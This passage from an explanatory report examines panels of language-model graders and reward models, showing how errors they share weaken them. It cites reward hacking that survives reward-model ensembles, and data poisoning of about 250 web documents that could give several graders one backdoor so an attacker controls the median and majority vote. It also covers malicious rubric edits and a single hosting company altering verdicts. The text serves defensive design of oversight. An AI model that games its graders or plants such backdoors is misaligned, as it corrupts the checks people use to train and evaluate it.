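Here b is any constant offset in the panel's scores for that prompt, and v is an upper bound on how widely the panel's error varies between answers, assuming that extreme errors are not very frequent. Adding graders shrinks the part of v that comes from their individual errors but not the part that comes from errors they share. In the experiment with math problems, averaging five judges reduced the overestimate compared with single judges, but the panel picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the candidates.

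In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained language models against groups of reward models. The groups reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models in a group made similar mistakes. Groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in their fine-tuning. This supports choosing graders with separate origins, although the study tested separate pretraining runs at one lab, not models from different companies.

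*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as a group of reward models grows, training converges on the model that best fits their average reward. If every reward model gives a feature the same bonus, the average includes that bonus and the student gets its full effect. A shared preference can cause trouble even when it is correct. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, four outside reward models all amplified a student's bias because they correctly preferred its better answers.

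To detect a shared error, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as trusted labels. If a stronger language model serves as the standard, its random errors can look like a flaw shared by the whole panel, because its score is subtracted from every grader's score. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards with unrelated errors would solve this problem, but good ones are hard to find. They tried two judges from different families, whose scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

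### How model families become related

Different companies' graders can share a flaw because their developers collect text from the same public web. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor. If an attacker published that many, several developers could collect them all. None of these studies has shown that this would give graders from different families the same working backdoor. If three graders out of five had it, the attacker would control both the median and the majority vote. An any-flag rule would be harder to defeat, since the attacker would have to stop all five from flagging.

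Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which can lead a judge to favor another company's model, as described earlier. Graders can inherit judgments the same way. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets Acharya and colleagues used, contains GPT-4's scores, so a reward model trained on those scores learns GPT-4's preferences whatever its base model. A hidden preference may not spread so easily through scores alone, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another family.

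Some of these links are not publicly known. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Two Meta models, one based on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The simplest explanation is that the Google and Writer models also have a common origin, though the answers alone can't prove it. A panel that treated the two as independent graders would have counted their shared errors as separate votes.

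A developer can check whether graders share weaknesses by testing them on questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes. This takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the training data, but it can't reveal a shared backdoor unless the test contains the trigger.

Graders from different model families can still depend on the same instructions or the same supplier. If all five receive one rubric, anyone who edits it can influence them all. Ding and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced the effect of a malicious edit but did not eliminate it. If the developer reaches all five through one hosting company, that company can change every verdict, and neither the median nor an any-flag rule protects against this.
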